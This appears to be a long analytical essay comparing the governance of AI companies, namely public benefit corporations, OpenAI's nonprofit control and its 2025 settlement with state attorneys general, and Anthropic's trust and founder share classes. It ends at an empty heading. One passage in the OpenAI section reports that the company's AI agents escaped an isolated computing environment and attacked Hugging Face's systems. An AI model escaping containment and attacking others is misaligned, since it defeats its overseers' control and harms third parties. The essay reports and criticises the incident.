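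This argument is persuasive for a private startup with a few venture investors, but parts of it fail once a company goes public. Someone who buys shares on the stock exchange has not signed any promise and does not need a good reputation among founders. The business judgment rule still protects the directors, but it protects them least when they openly say that they gave up profit for the public benefit.

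Weiss acknowledges that if directors must serve shareholders' returns, a shareholder could argue that they breached that duty by agreeing to a veto designed to override those returns. Weiss expects such a claim to fail. It would be weaker still in a PBC, because the directors may consider the public benefit when they grant the veto. The PBC form does little by itself, but its most useful contribution may be that it makes stronger devices, such as Anthropic's trust, easier to defend in court.

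### Takeovers

The case for the PBC is stronger when someone wants to buy the company. Directors can defend almost any caution as good for shareholders in the long run, but shareholders who are about to receive cash for all their shares won't benefit from the company's future. Delaware courts then expect the directors of an ordinary corporation to seek the best price. Weiss accepts, in a footnote, that it is generally inappropriate in that situation for directors to consider the interests of anyone but shareholders.

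Suppose a board has decided to sell, and a careful buyer offers $95 a share while a reckless one offers $100. Directors of an ordinary corporation would normally have to prefer the higher offer, but directors of a public benefit corporation could recommend the lower one because of what the reckless buyer might do with the technology.

In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argued that Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police a public forum. He may overstate this, since a Delaware board that hasn't decided to sell can often refuse a bid. But the directors of a public benefit corporation could refuse with much less legal risk.

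The directors would gain time and a good legal reason, but they couldn't resist indefinitely. Shareholders usually have to approve a merger, so they could reject the $95 offer and elect directors who preferred the other one. Buyers can also get a company's employees and technology without a merger. In 2024, Amazon, Google and Microsoft hired employees and licensed technology from the AI startups Adept, Character.AI and Inflection, respectively, and Inflection was a PBC. Very few buyers could afford a company worth a trillion dollars, so protection against takeovers matters more to smaller AI companies than to OpenAI or Anthropic.

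### Money for benefit corporations

If the public benefit corporation (PBC) form seriously threatened profits, we would expect venture investors to avoid it. Dorff and colleagues tested this with every Delaware PBC they could find that had raised money between 2013 and 2019. They found 295, which raised more than $2.5 billion in 707 rounds. Ten companies received over half of the money, and the insurer Lemonade alone raised about $480 million.

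Most of the leading investors were conventional. Of the ten whose PBC rounds raised the most in total, only Omidyar Network aimed at social impact as well as profit. But these investors seemed to commit less to PBCs, with a median round of $2 million, against $2.9 million for the other companies they funded. The gap was small for the youngest companies but wide in later venture rounds, at $5 million against $21 million.

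Dorff and colleagues also found that PBCs selling to consumers raised about twice as much per company as other PBCs. This might mean investors valued the label mainly as marketing, although the data can't show their motives.

Chen and Mezzanotti's larger study is more favourable to PBCs. More than 6,000 PBCs had registered in Delaware by the end of 2024, about 1 percent of the corporations formed there since 2013. Within three years of their founding, 11.2 percent of PBC startups had raised venture capital, compared with 5.6 percent of other startups. The gap narrowed to 2.9 percentage points when the comparison excluded companies that had converted later and matched startups by age, industry and state. In contrast to the earlier study, Chen and Mezzanotti found that venture-backed PBCs raised similar amounts to comparable companies, and that their investors did at least as well when they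 sold.

Among companies that converted to PBCs and raised venture capital, nearly 80 percent converted after the first investment, when investors could often have vetoed the change. Chen and Mezzanotti attribute much of the demand for PBCs to investors who care about social goals. Venture investment in PBCs fell in states that limited how far public pension funds could consider such goals. A company's access to investors who support its mission thus depends partly on pension fund rules that founders don't control.

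Both studies are evidence against the claim that the public benefit form keeps companies from raising capital, but neither shows that the form changes what a company does. Chen and Mezzanotti conclude from the investors' good results that these investments are not window-dressing, but a profitable sale shows only that the business was sound. Investors may also accept the form because they expect it to cost them little.

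### Veeva, Etsy and xAI

In February 2021, Veeva became the first listed company to convert to a PBC, after winning 99 percent of a shareholder vote the month before. Cooley PubCo's share numbers imply that the ten-vote shares held by Veeva's founders and other early holders carried about 52 percent of all votes, but a 99 percent result means that nearly all the other shareholders who voted also agreed. Veeva had told shareholders that conversion would win customers' trust and improve long-term returns, so the vote is weak evidence of whether they would accept a public purpose that reduced returns.

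Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, wasn't a PBC but held a certification from B Lab, a nonprofit that rates companies' social and environmental conduct. To keep the certification, Etsy would have had to become a PBC. In 2017, two years after its stock market listing, investors demanded higher profits, and the board replaced the chief executive and cut staff. Later that year Etsy gave up the certification. Investor pressure is the most likely explanation, but converting would also have required approval from holders of two-thirds of the shares at the time, and no listed company had yet converted.

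Musk incorporated the AI company xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. On paper, its obligations were stricter than Delaware's. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment of the company's effect on society and the environment, and a published report. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* reports that xAI dropped the status in May 2024, during Musk's legal fight with OpenAI. A year later, Sam Altman still named xAI as an example when he told OpenAI's staff that PBCs had become standard among its rivals. If a close competitor hadn't noticed the change, the status had probably done little to set xAI apart.

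## Control by a nonprofit: OpenAI

OpenAI has a safeguard that an ordinary PBC lacks because a charity controls its for-profit company. If the charity gives up something it should have kept, a state attorney general can object on the public's behalf. In 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California used this power to keep OpenAI under its nonprofit's control, although investors still got much of what they wanted.

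The table condenses the structure's history, which Weiss recounts in more detail.

| Version | Who chooses the board | What investors can earn | Who can object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit, 2015 | The directors choose one another | Nothing, since there are only donors | The attorneys general |
| Capped-profit company, 2019 | The nonprofit's board controls the company | Up to 100 times their money in the first round, reportedly less in later ones | The nonprofit's board and the attorneys general |
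| Plan of December 2024, later dropped | Shareholders, with the nonprofit as one of them | Reportedly no limit for at least some holders | The attorneys general before the change, large shareholders after it |
| PBC, October 2025 | The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director | No announced limit | The Foundation, the attorneys general and large shareholders |

### From donations to capped profits

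OpenAI's first backers promised $1 billion in donations and got no shares in return. According to press reports of its 2016 bylaws, the directors appointed and removed one another. Such a board was protected from investors' votes, but no other outsider could vote out a bad director either, so outside oversight was left to the state attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

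When the donations fell short, OpenAI created its for-profit company in 2019 and put it under the nonprofit's control. Investors and employees accepted an operating agreement that put the company's duty to the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit (quoted in Frazier, 2025, *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*).

This duty was stricter than the balancing duty of a PBC's directors. OpenAI could impose it because it used a limited liability company, and the founders of such companies can rewrite managers' duties almost as they like. OpenAI also said that most of the nonprofit's directors owned no shares in the company. Microsoft had a nonvoting observer on the board for a time.

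### How the profit cap worked

A profit cap limits what investors or employees can earn from their shares and sends any excess elsewhere, in this case to the nonprofit. OpenAI set the cap for its first investors at 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could earn at most $1 billion. If their stake would otherwise have paid $3 billion, the nonprofit would have received the other $2 billion. Later investors reportedly accepted lower caps. The cap on Microsoft's first $1 billion was rumoured to be 20 times, or $20 billion.

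OpenAI said it wanted the cap to ensure that most of the value it created benefited everyone, and to give investors and staff less reason to put profit ahead of safety. The cap weakens the profit motive only for people who expect to reach it. An investor who has already reached it gains nothing if a rushed product doubles the company's value, and could still lose money if the product causes a disaster. But a cap of 100 times the original investment hardly affects anyone until the company has grown about a hundredfold.

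### Two objections to profit caps

Weiss argues that a cap on returns has little effect on strategic investors, who also gain from doing business with the company. In a survey of 79 corporate venture units, only 11 percent put financial goals ahead of strategic ones. A cloud company can profit by selling computing power to a startup or by getting early access to its technology, and a cap on returns from the startup's shares limits neither.

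Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI show how large these other gains can be. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services as part of the October 2025 restructuring. If Microsoft kept 20 cents of each dollar as profit, it would make $50 billion, well above the rumoured $20 billion limit on returns from its first investment. Microsoft also kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until somebody verifies that OpenAI has built AGI, whichever comes first. The earlier structure had partly limited this kind of gain, because OpenAI excluded AGI from what it licensed to Microsoft.

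The objection holds for Microsoft, but some other investors cared about the cap. Weiss cites a Reuters report that a $6.6 billion funding round in 2024 depended on OpenAI restructuring and removing the cap within two years. This suggests that those investors thought their returns might reach it.

The other objection is that capped shareholders may oppose worthwhile long-term bets, including bets on safety. In Weiss's example, two shareholders each own half of a company worth $100 million. A new safety feature is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million, by preventing lawsuits, or to lower it to $90 million, because of its cost. The average outcome is a gain of $5 million. The effect on a shareholder depends on the cap:

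| Cap on the shareholder's half | Payout if the feature succeeds | Payout if it fails | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, or $500 million | $60 million | $45 million | Gain of $2.5 million |
| $50 million | $50 million | $45 million | Loss of $2.5 million |
| $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | None |

The shareholder with a $50 million cap bears half of any loss and gets none of the gain, so they have a financial reason to oppose the feature. With a $5 million cap, the shareholder has no financial reason to care, so even a slight concern for the public would lead them to support it.

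The arithmetic is right, but it also applies to reckless bets. Suppose the same company could rush out an untested product that is equally likely to raise the company's value to $150 million or lower it to $70 million. An uncapped shareholder gains $5 million on average and favours the release. A shareholder with a $50 million cap loses $7.5 million on average and opposes it. A cap close to the expected payout therefore discourages risk-taking in general, which may be good for safety when the largest risks are hurried releases.

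Much safety work is also like insurance, costing a little to prevent a large loss. Capped shareholders suffer such losses too, so they have good reason to pay for it. Once their shares are worth well more than the cap, the money comes out of the excess that would go to the nonprofit.

In Weiss's example, each shareholder can also veto safety decisions. At OpenAI, the nonprofit's board had the final say, so capped investors could influence these decisions only through informal pressure. The objection supports setting a cap carefully but gives little reason to abolish it.

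### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the company into a PBC in which the nonprofit would own shares but no longer have control. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review in October, after news of the plan came out.

In April 2025, a group of AI researchers, legal scholars and former OpenAI employees, including three Nobel laureates, sent both attorneys general an open letter called "Not for Private Gain". They asked the officials to stop the restructuring because it would remove most or all of the safeguards that OpenAI itself had called important to its charitable purpose.

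OpenAI argued that it needed the plan because its mission required more capital. But in 2019 its president, Greg Brockman, said that its goal was for AGI to go well for the world and that OpenAI did not have to be the one to build it. If the charity doesn't need to build AGI first, it has a weaker claim that it must give up control to fund that effort. Frazier points out that courts in both states can consider statements like Brockman's when they interpret a charity's founding documents.

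On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, a decision it said it made after talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. Musk was also suing to block the original plan, so the officials may not have been the only reason for the change. Still, OpenAI gave up a plan that it and its investors wanted, and no public official would have had similar authority over the mission of an ordinary PBC.

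Page Hedley, a former employee who signed the letter, told Frazier that the announcement had "little impact" on his concerns. A second letter, on 12 May, objected that the new plan dropped the limit on profits and might not oblige the company to put its mission first. Three days later, OpenAI (2025) wrote to California's attorney general in reply to a separate petition against its plans, maintaining that it was complying with its legal obligations and would continue to do so.

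### What the attorneys general obtained

The October 2025 settlement kept the OpenAI Foundation in control of the company through its Class N shares. In a signed agreement, the California Department of Justice (2025) set out what these shares allow the Foundation to do. They give it power over the directors, and the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change the stated mission, sell itself or its main assets, or issue more Class N shares. The Foundation's board can also give up the shares it holds.

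The settlement also produced the rule that the company's directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but can't be one of its directors. These terms are much stronger than a PBC's ordinary duty to balance interests. But what they cover depends on what counts as safety, and Bracy notes that the company's certificate of incorporation doesn't define the term.

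The state's own powers are more limited. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a serious weakening of the Class N shares. This gives the attorney general time to investigate and go to court, but no veto. The Foundation's representatives must be available to meet the attorney general's staff twice a year, and senior company staff must be available four times a year. The company must also publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission. Delaware obtained a promise of advance notice of significant governance changes.

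Neither California's agreement nor Delaware's published list of conditions limits what investors can earn. OpenAI says all shareholders now own the same kind of ordinary stock, which rises in value with the company's success. That implies the caps on their earnings are gone, although Not For Private Gain complained in November 2025 that OpenAI hadn't disclosed details of the caps.

In exchange for its claim on profits above the caps, the Foundation received its 26 percent stake, worth about $130 billion at the time. It also got the right to further shares if OpenAI's value grows tenfold within fifteen years, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many. Whether this was a good exchange depends on how valuable the company becomes. For illustration, suppose the caps on all investors and staff had added up to $1 trillion:

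| Total that OpenAI eventually pays out | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26 percent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.25 trillion | $250 billion | $325 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

On these figures, the ordinary shares are better for the nonprofit until OpenAI is worth about $1.35 trillion. Above that, the caps are better, though the extra shares would close some of the gap. The nonprofit exchanged an uncertain claim on enormous wealth for a large and fairly dependable endowment, a trade many charities would accept. But it gave up the most in the case for which OpenAI had adopted the caps, where AGI made the company extraordinarily valuable.

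Delaware hired an investment bank, Moelis, to analyse the transaction, and California agreed not to object partly on the basis that its terms were financially fair or reasonable for the nonprofit. The cap had also limited how much investors and staff could gain from higher profits. Neither assessment replaces that limit, and investors and staff now gain from every additional dollar of profit.

### One group of directors on two boards

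The Foundation's board is supposed to supervise the company's board, but nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sit on both, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published a year after the settlement.

If the Foundation decides by simple majority, replacing the company's board takes six votes. The two directors who serve only on the Foundation's board would need to persuade four colleagues who also sit on the company's board.

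The two roles also carry different duties. Suppose the company could earn $5 billion a year from a feature that makes users more dependent on its chatbot. The nine must serve the mission as Foundation directors. As company directors, they must consider only the mission if the feature raises a safety issue, but otherwise they may also weigh the $5 billion. They would largely decide for themselves whether it raises a safety issue. The California agreement requires yearly training on these duties, provided by the company's own compliance chief and outside lawyers.

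California also required most of the company's directors to be independent. Independent directors can't be employees or have interests that might compromise their judgment, but the company's board decides whether they have such interests. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* concludes that the nonprofit's control is weaker than it was when, at least in theory, profit played no part in its decisions.

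OpenAI has listed Adam D'Angelo and its chair, Bret Taylor, as independent directors of the nonprofit. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Taylor runs a company that partners with OpenAI, and D'Angelo owns shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the settlement. A director can therefore meet the board's definition of independence and still have a financial interest in OpenAI's growth, though neither fact shows that a director acted improperly.

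### The first year

Both states gave the Foundation a year to have a second director who didn't sit on the company's board. The two bank chief executives who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, didn't count because they sit on both boards. On 9 September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its own board but not the company's. He is an AI safety researcher who has advised the US government.

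California's agreement refers to a "current" Foundation director, which could mean somebody already on the board when OpenAI signed. Delaware's condition doesn't include that word, and even *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement. It criticizes the timing, because the appointment came about seven weeks before the deadline and during an uproar over OpenAI's safety practices. Christiano's expertise makes the appointment more than a formality, but adding his vote doesn't change who has the majority.

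The uproar came after OpenAI's AI agents escaped from an isolated computing environment in July and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that shortly before the incident, OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which worked on severe risks. It also repeats Not For Private Gain's doubt that a few part-time directors can do the safety committee's job.

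The committee is best known for its power to halt public releases, but using it would have come too late in this incident because the agents did their damage from inside OpenAI. The relevant power was the committee's oversight of safety practices during development. The incident is the most serious test of the new structure so far, and the structure did not prevent the attack. This doesn't prove that the committee neglected its work, because even good supervision can miss things.

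OpenAI has responded by presenting itself as a company that wants stricter rules. After the incident, it asked California's governor to strengthen the state's AI safety law with shutdown controls and independent audits. It also disclosed several other safety incidents. *OpenAI Report Card* objects that the company's own reforms remain voluntary.

The same critics object that OpenAI removed safety from the wording of its mission. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who is sceptical of the structure for other reasons, considers this unimportant because the Foundation keeps its safety duties and veto. In an interview for *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried worried more about the long term. He said that Altman had selected the current board, which probably wouldn't do anything drastic. But he said later boards might harm both investors and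 the mission, as he thinks the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 did.

Fried fears that the Foundation will use its power badly, while the critics fear that it won't use that power at all. Either could happen under the settlement, which gives the Foundation strong powers and lets its directors decide when to use them.

The attorneys general are the main check on those directors, and they are still active. California's office has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, according to Bracy, and has announced an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports a separate investigation by 42 states into matters such as user data and the treatment of children. That investigation doesn't depend on OpenAI's charitable status, because states can investigate any company that may have harmed consumers. Frazier doubts that state officials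 have the resources to supervise a company like OpenAI, and thinks Congress should give the job to a better-funded national authority.

### What the Musk trial decided

Musk helped to found OpenAI as a nonprofit and later sued it and Altman over its turn towards profit. On 18 May 2026 a federal jury ruled against him. The verdict removed a serious threat to the restructuring, but it does not by itself show that OpenAI has been faithful to its mission. A jury can also reject a lawsuit because the plaintiff sued too late or never received the promise he relied on.

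The jury didn't have to decide whether the Foundation is keeping its 2025 promises or what "safety and security" covers, so those questions remain open. The attorneys general were not parties to the case, so they can still enforce charity law and their own agreements. The trial also brought out new evidence about OpenAI's leaders, including testimony from former directors that Altman had misled them.

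### Progress towards a stock market listing

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US securities regulator, the first formal step towards a listing. It hadn't chosen a date, and Fox Business' *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* quotes it as saying that some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company. By early December it was aiming to list in the first half of 2027.

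OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the press have explained the delay of its IPO differently. Altman said in September that it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" because of everything happening with safety (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). But by late June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) had already reported that Altman might wait to get a valuation of $1 trillion. That was before the Hugging Face attack, so the safety concerns he raised in September can't be the whole explanation.

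Money is probably a large part of it. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026), summarizing a *Financial Times* report, describes OpenAI's difficulty completing a private funding round. In September OpenAI wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Demand fell short, so it reduced its targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion, and by early November it had received about $11 billion. Its operating loss for the third quarter was about $13.5 billion, and according to one forecast it will use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027.

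A company that needs this much money must keep attracting new investors, and they may not like the Foundation's powers. Bracy says OpenAI would be the first US charity to take a company it controls public, and wants the regulator to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI fully discloses the risks of that arrangement. Fried told Gioino that if the structure lowered the price investors would pay, he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the 2025 settlement. OpenAI couldn't withdraw from California's agreement on its own, because ending it requires both sides' written consent. But voters elect the attorneys general of both states, and a future one could agree to terms the present ones would refuse.

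## Control by a trust and by founders: Anthropic

No charity controls Anthropic, so state attorneys general don't supervise it as they do OpenAI. Its founders instead set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) as a private mission guardian, meaning a body that holds power over a company to protect its mission and has no investor's stake in it. Since Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, the trust has shared control with the seven founders, who hold a narrow majority of shareholders' general votes. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who can say no when commercial pressure conflicts with the company's commitment to responsible AI. The answer depends on what each party wants, and in some cases Anthropic's employees decide.

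### The 2023 design

Anthropic's first investment documents, from 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, lawyers looked for weaknesses in the plan, and the committee became a trust. After a large funding round in 2023, Anthropic created Class T shares and gave them all to the trust.

The Class T shares had almost no financial value and existed to elect directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the company's outside lawyers, helped draft the arrangement and describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust would start with one of five board seats and gain a second and a third as time passed or as the company raised set amounts of money. Anthropic promised the trust a majority within four years, regardless of how much the company raised. It chose to add the seats gradually because it wanted time to correct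 an untried structure and expected the need for a check on the company to grow with its effects on outsiders.

An ordinary trust has beneficiaries, such as children who inherit money, and they can sue a trustee who neglects them. The LTBT is a purpose trust, which under Delaware law can pursue an aim without beneficiaries. Its aim matches the company's. The trustees must see that Anthropic combines profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects, so they can't ignore investors' returns.

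The trust has no beneficiaries, so someone else has to enforce the trustees' duties. Morley and colleagues name the company and groups of shareholders who have owned enough of it for long enough. The trust is supposed to restrain these same parties, and they have much more reason to sue trustees who neglect profit than trustees who neglect safety.

The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information they reasonably need, although the company may withhold customers' secrets or refuse requests that cost far more than they are worth. The company must also warn the trustees before certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model as an example. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes a stronger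 power to block important decisions. The two accounts are compatible if the trustees block decisions through the directors they elect, and loops presumes the warnings are meant to let them do this.

### The trustees and their record

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Jason Matheny of the research organization RAND, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Zach Robinson of the charity group Effective Ventures, and Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, but they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Each term lasts one year, so trustees regularly decide whether to keep one another.

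By October 2026 only Shah, who chairs the trust, remained from the original five trustees. The others were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. One seat was empty. When it announced Bernanke's appointment in July, Anthropic (2026) emphasized that trustees own no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors.

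A trustee's departure for a job at Anthropic weakens that claim a little. In January, Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, to the trust. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he left in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. Trustees who might want a job at Anthropic have a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, though Cuéllar's move doesn't show that he was lenient. Requiring trustees to wait a few years before working there would largely remove that reason.

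The trustees' most visible work has been choosing directors. They elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft; Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur; and, in April 2026, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Narasimhan's appointment meant that the trust had chosen four of the seven directors. Kreps resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in late October, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. Under the charter in force before the listing, as loops points out, the chief executive broke ties. For at least five months, therefore, the trust lacked the majority it was entitled to, and the executive whom the board was supposed to supervise held the casting vote.

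Anthropic credits the trust with "impartial oversight" of how well the company advances its mission. The trustees also contributed a closing commentary to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026). Outsiders can't tell from appointments or a commentary whether the trust has ever made Anthropic do something it would not otherwise have done. Trustees may have changed decisions in private, but the public can't be reassured by changes it doesn't know about.

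### Five classes of shares

Before the listing, Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company wanted to give them extra votes to help protect them from outside shareholders. Anthropic then asked its existing shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

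The table is based on Anthropic's prospectus and on Lichtenberg.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The trust, which has a single share | Elects and removes the trust's directors | No |
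| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which has a single share | 50.1 percent of general votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Class N shares generally turn into Class A shares when a partner sells them to an unrelated buyer. Anthropic also put about 5 percent of the company, in Class N shares, into a fund for public benefit, so the fund has money to give away but no say over the company.

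The founders' Class F share always carries 50.1 percent of the votes, however many new shares Anthropic sells. This percentage doesn't depend on how many ordinary shares the founders own, so they can keep control even if they give away most of their wealth, as they have pledged to do. Four of the seven founders can decide how to vote the share. If there is no majority, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

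This means the number of people in control can shrink. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the rule as requiring a majority of the continuing founders. If only three were left, two of them could direct 50.1 percent of the votes. Two of the current seven, chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei, are brother and sister.

Dario Amodei also has some votes beyond the founders' joint share. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes two irrevocable agreements that let him vote shares belonging to charities. The IPO exhibits also show that employees lose their Class E shares if they go to work for a rival.

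### Who fills the seven seats

The trust and the founders together can elect the whole board. The trust elects three directors by itself. Shareholders elect another three, and the founders decide those elections with their 50.1 percent. Before the listing, holders of preferred shares elected one of these three directors separately, but now the founders can fill that seat too.

The trust nominates the seventh director, who could break a tie between the two groups. But Ortutay reports that the board's nominating committee must consent to this director's appointment and any removal, and that the founders will probably control the committee. Daniela Amodei is a member of the committee. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on such a committee, but they exempt a "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board.

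The committee can refuse the trust's nominee and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article. It can do the same when the trust tries to remove the seventh director without alleging misconduct. Ortutay's account leaves out the employees, which makes the founders look stronger than they are. Descriptions of the trust as simply electing four of seven directors understate the founders' power.

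The committee's role may leave the trust with less control over choosing directors than it had before. Under the charter that loops read before the listing, the trust elected all four of its directors without anyone's consent. However, a separate voting agreement, still secret at the time, might already have limited its choice.

### The trustees want a new chief executive

If Dario Amodei wanted to release a model that the trustees considered dangerous, they could not stop the release or dismiss him, because both decisions belong to the board and the managers it supervises. Dismissing him would take four votes on a full board of seven.

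The trustees can count on at most three board votes, those of their own three directors. These directors don't have to obey the trust, but it can replace any who disagree. The shareholders' three directors owe their seats to the founders, and in October two of them were the Amodeis. Even if Dario Amodei didn't vote on a motion about his own job, the trust's three directors could face three opponents, and the motion would fail on a tie.

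The seventh director therefore has the deciding vote. If this director sides with the trust, the trustees win four to three. If not, the trustees can try to install someone else, and if the nominating committee refuses, the employees decide.

The trustees would probably lose such a vote unless they had already convinced the staff. Anthropic's employees work for the chief executive, and many own shares that might fall in value if he left suddenly. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, staff threatened to leave with him. Anthropic's rule at least gives employees a formal vote, so the trustees would know whom they had to persuade. But employees who are worried enough about safety to move to a rival lose that vote.

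### The founders want to override the trustees

The founders also start with three directors and need the seventh. Only the trust can nominate that director, but the founders can refuse each nominee, and the seat stays empty if the employees support them every time. Under the old charter a vacancy favoured the founders, because the chief executive broke ties. If the listed company has kept that rule, the founders can win a dispute by continuing to refuse nominees.

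Replacing the trustees is harder. The founders can advise on new trustees, but only the current trustees elect them. To get rid of an uncooperative trust, the founders would have to change its rules or abolish it.

The supermajority rule of 2023 lets shareholders do this without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called it a "failsafe" for an experimental structure, and the required majority would rise as the trust gained seats. Published accounts differ on which documents contain the rule. Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it was in the trust agreement, the company's charter and the related contracts. loops examined the charter of September 2026 and found no provision for overriding the trust. Under that charter, converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required both the trust's consent and a supermajority of several share classes.

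Anthropic has amended its charter since 2023, so each account may have been correct when it was written. If so, the failsafe must be in the trust agreement, as loops suspected. The charter's protection would then be weaker than it looks, because shareholders who could rewrite the agreement could also change who consents on the trust's behalf.

Neither of the 2023 accounts gives a percentage, and neither does loops. Anyone who needs the exact current threshold must look in the trust agreement, which Anthropic made public with its prospectus in October 2026. But the founders' new share affects who could reach almost any threshold. Suppose a vote to remove the trust counts shares in the same way as a general shareholder vote. The founders would begin with 50.1 percent and need some Class A votes as well:

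| If removal requires | Part of the Class A votes the founders need |
| --- | --- |
| Two-thirds of all votes | 33 percent |
| 75 percent | 50 percent |
| 85 percent | 70 percent |

The founders' own Class A shares would count towards these figures. The other shareholders could collect at most 49.9 percent, so they couldn't remove the trust against the founders' wishes under any of these thresholds. If the agreement leaves the Class F share out of the count, large investors would matter far more, because the founders own only about a tenth of the company.

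In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. This fits the procedure for the seventh seat. On all these accounts, the founders need support from employees or other shareholders, so the trust does restrain them. It restrains them least when the whole company agrees with its leaders, which is also when an outside check would be most useful.

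### Public shareholders want a change of course

Suppose public shareholders think Anthropic spends too much on safety. If 90 percent of the Class A votes support a proposal to spend less, that is only about 45 percent of all general votes, so the founders can defeat it alone. Anthropic warns buyers in its prospectus that they generally can't affect the outcome of any vote "regardless of how they vote".

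If the founders deadlocked, however, their share would split 90 to 10 like the Class A votes, and the proposal would pass. The seven founders can't tie on a yes-or-no question if they all vote, so a deadlock would require an abstention or a departure. Even if it passed, a shareholder proposal about business policy would usually only advise the board. Electing directors would matter more, but public shareholders could elect at most three of the seven directors while the trust exists.

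The public's position will improve only slowly when the founders leave. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that once the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, so only about a third of the directors will face election in any year. Companies once commonly used this arrangement to discourage hostile takeovers, but large US companies have mostly abandoned it because it makes them less responsive to shareholders.

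Unhappy shareholders can still sell their shares, or sue the directors for balancing profit and public benefit badly, though such lawsuits are unlikely to succeed. If enough of them sell, the share price falls, which hurts employees and makes it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. Shareholders can therefore put pressure on the company without winning a vote.

The same rules would also block shareholders who wanted more caution. If the founders decided to rush, pension funds worried about AI accidents would have no more power than investors who wanted higher profits.

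### How well the structure protects the mission

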